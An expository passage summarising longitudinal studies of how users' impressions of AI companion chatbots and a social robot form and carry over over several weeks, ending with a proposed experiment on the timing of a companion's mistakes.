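Researchers have to question the same person repeatedly to see how that person's mental model changes. Hwang, Li and colleagues did this in *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) with users of AI companions, which are chatbots such as Replika that people talk to as friends or partners. They first surveyed 303 users about their own companions. They then asked some of these users to talk to an unfamiliar, general-purpose chatbot called Study Bot once a week for four weeks and describe their impressions after each conversation. About a quarter of the 110 people who took part in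 this second stage dropped out before the end.

Participants at first saw Study Bot differently from their own companions, but by the third week their views of the two were significantly more alike. People's impressions of their own companion strongly predicted what they thought of Study Bot. Biswas and colleagues found a similar carryover between tasks in the laboratory.

In Hwang and colleagues' study, however, the influence of participants' old companion chatbots seems to have grown after the first meeting with Study Bot. Participants may have gradually come to see Study Bot in a familiar role, or they may have discovered that two chatbots built on similar technology behave alike. A comparison group talking to a deliberately different chatbot would help to separate these explanations. If people in that group also came to see the new chatbot as more like their own companions, the old mental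 model would be the likelier cause.

An impression formed in one conversation may not last a month, and some impressions may take longer to form than others. In *What's on your mind?*, a laboratory study by Ning, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2026), forty people had three conversations with a social robot about personal concerns, which the robot related to pictures on cards. Participants' trust in the robot's competence and reliability developed early, while their sense that it cared about them developed more gradually. Both kinds of trust were higher when the robot spoke warmly and remembered earlier topics.

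If the same is true of companion chatbots, an early mistake would mainly affect how competent a user thinks the chatbot is, because she would not yet have a firm view of its intentions. A later mistake might feel more like a betrayal. Neither study tested this, since neither made the agent fail on purpose. Researchers could test it by having a companion forget something important the user had told it, in the first week for some people and the fourth for others, and then recording who keeps talking to it.
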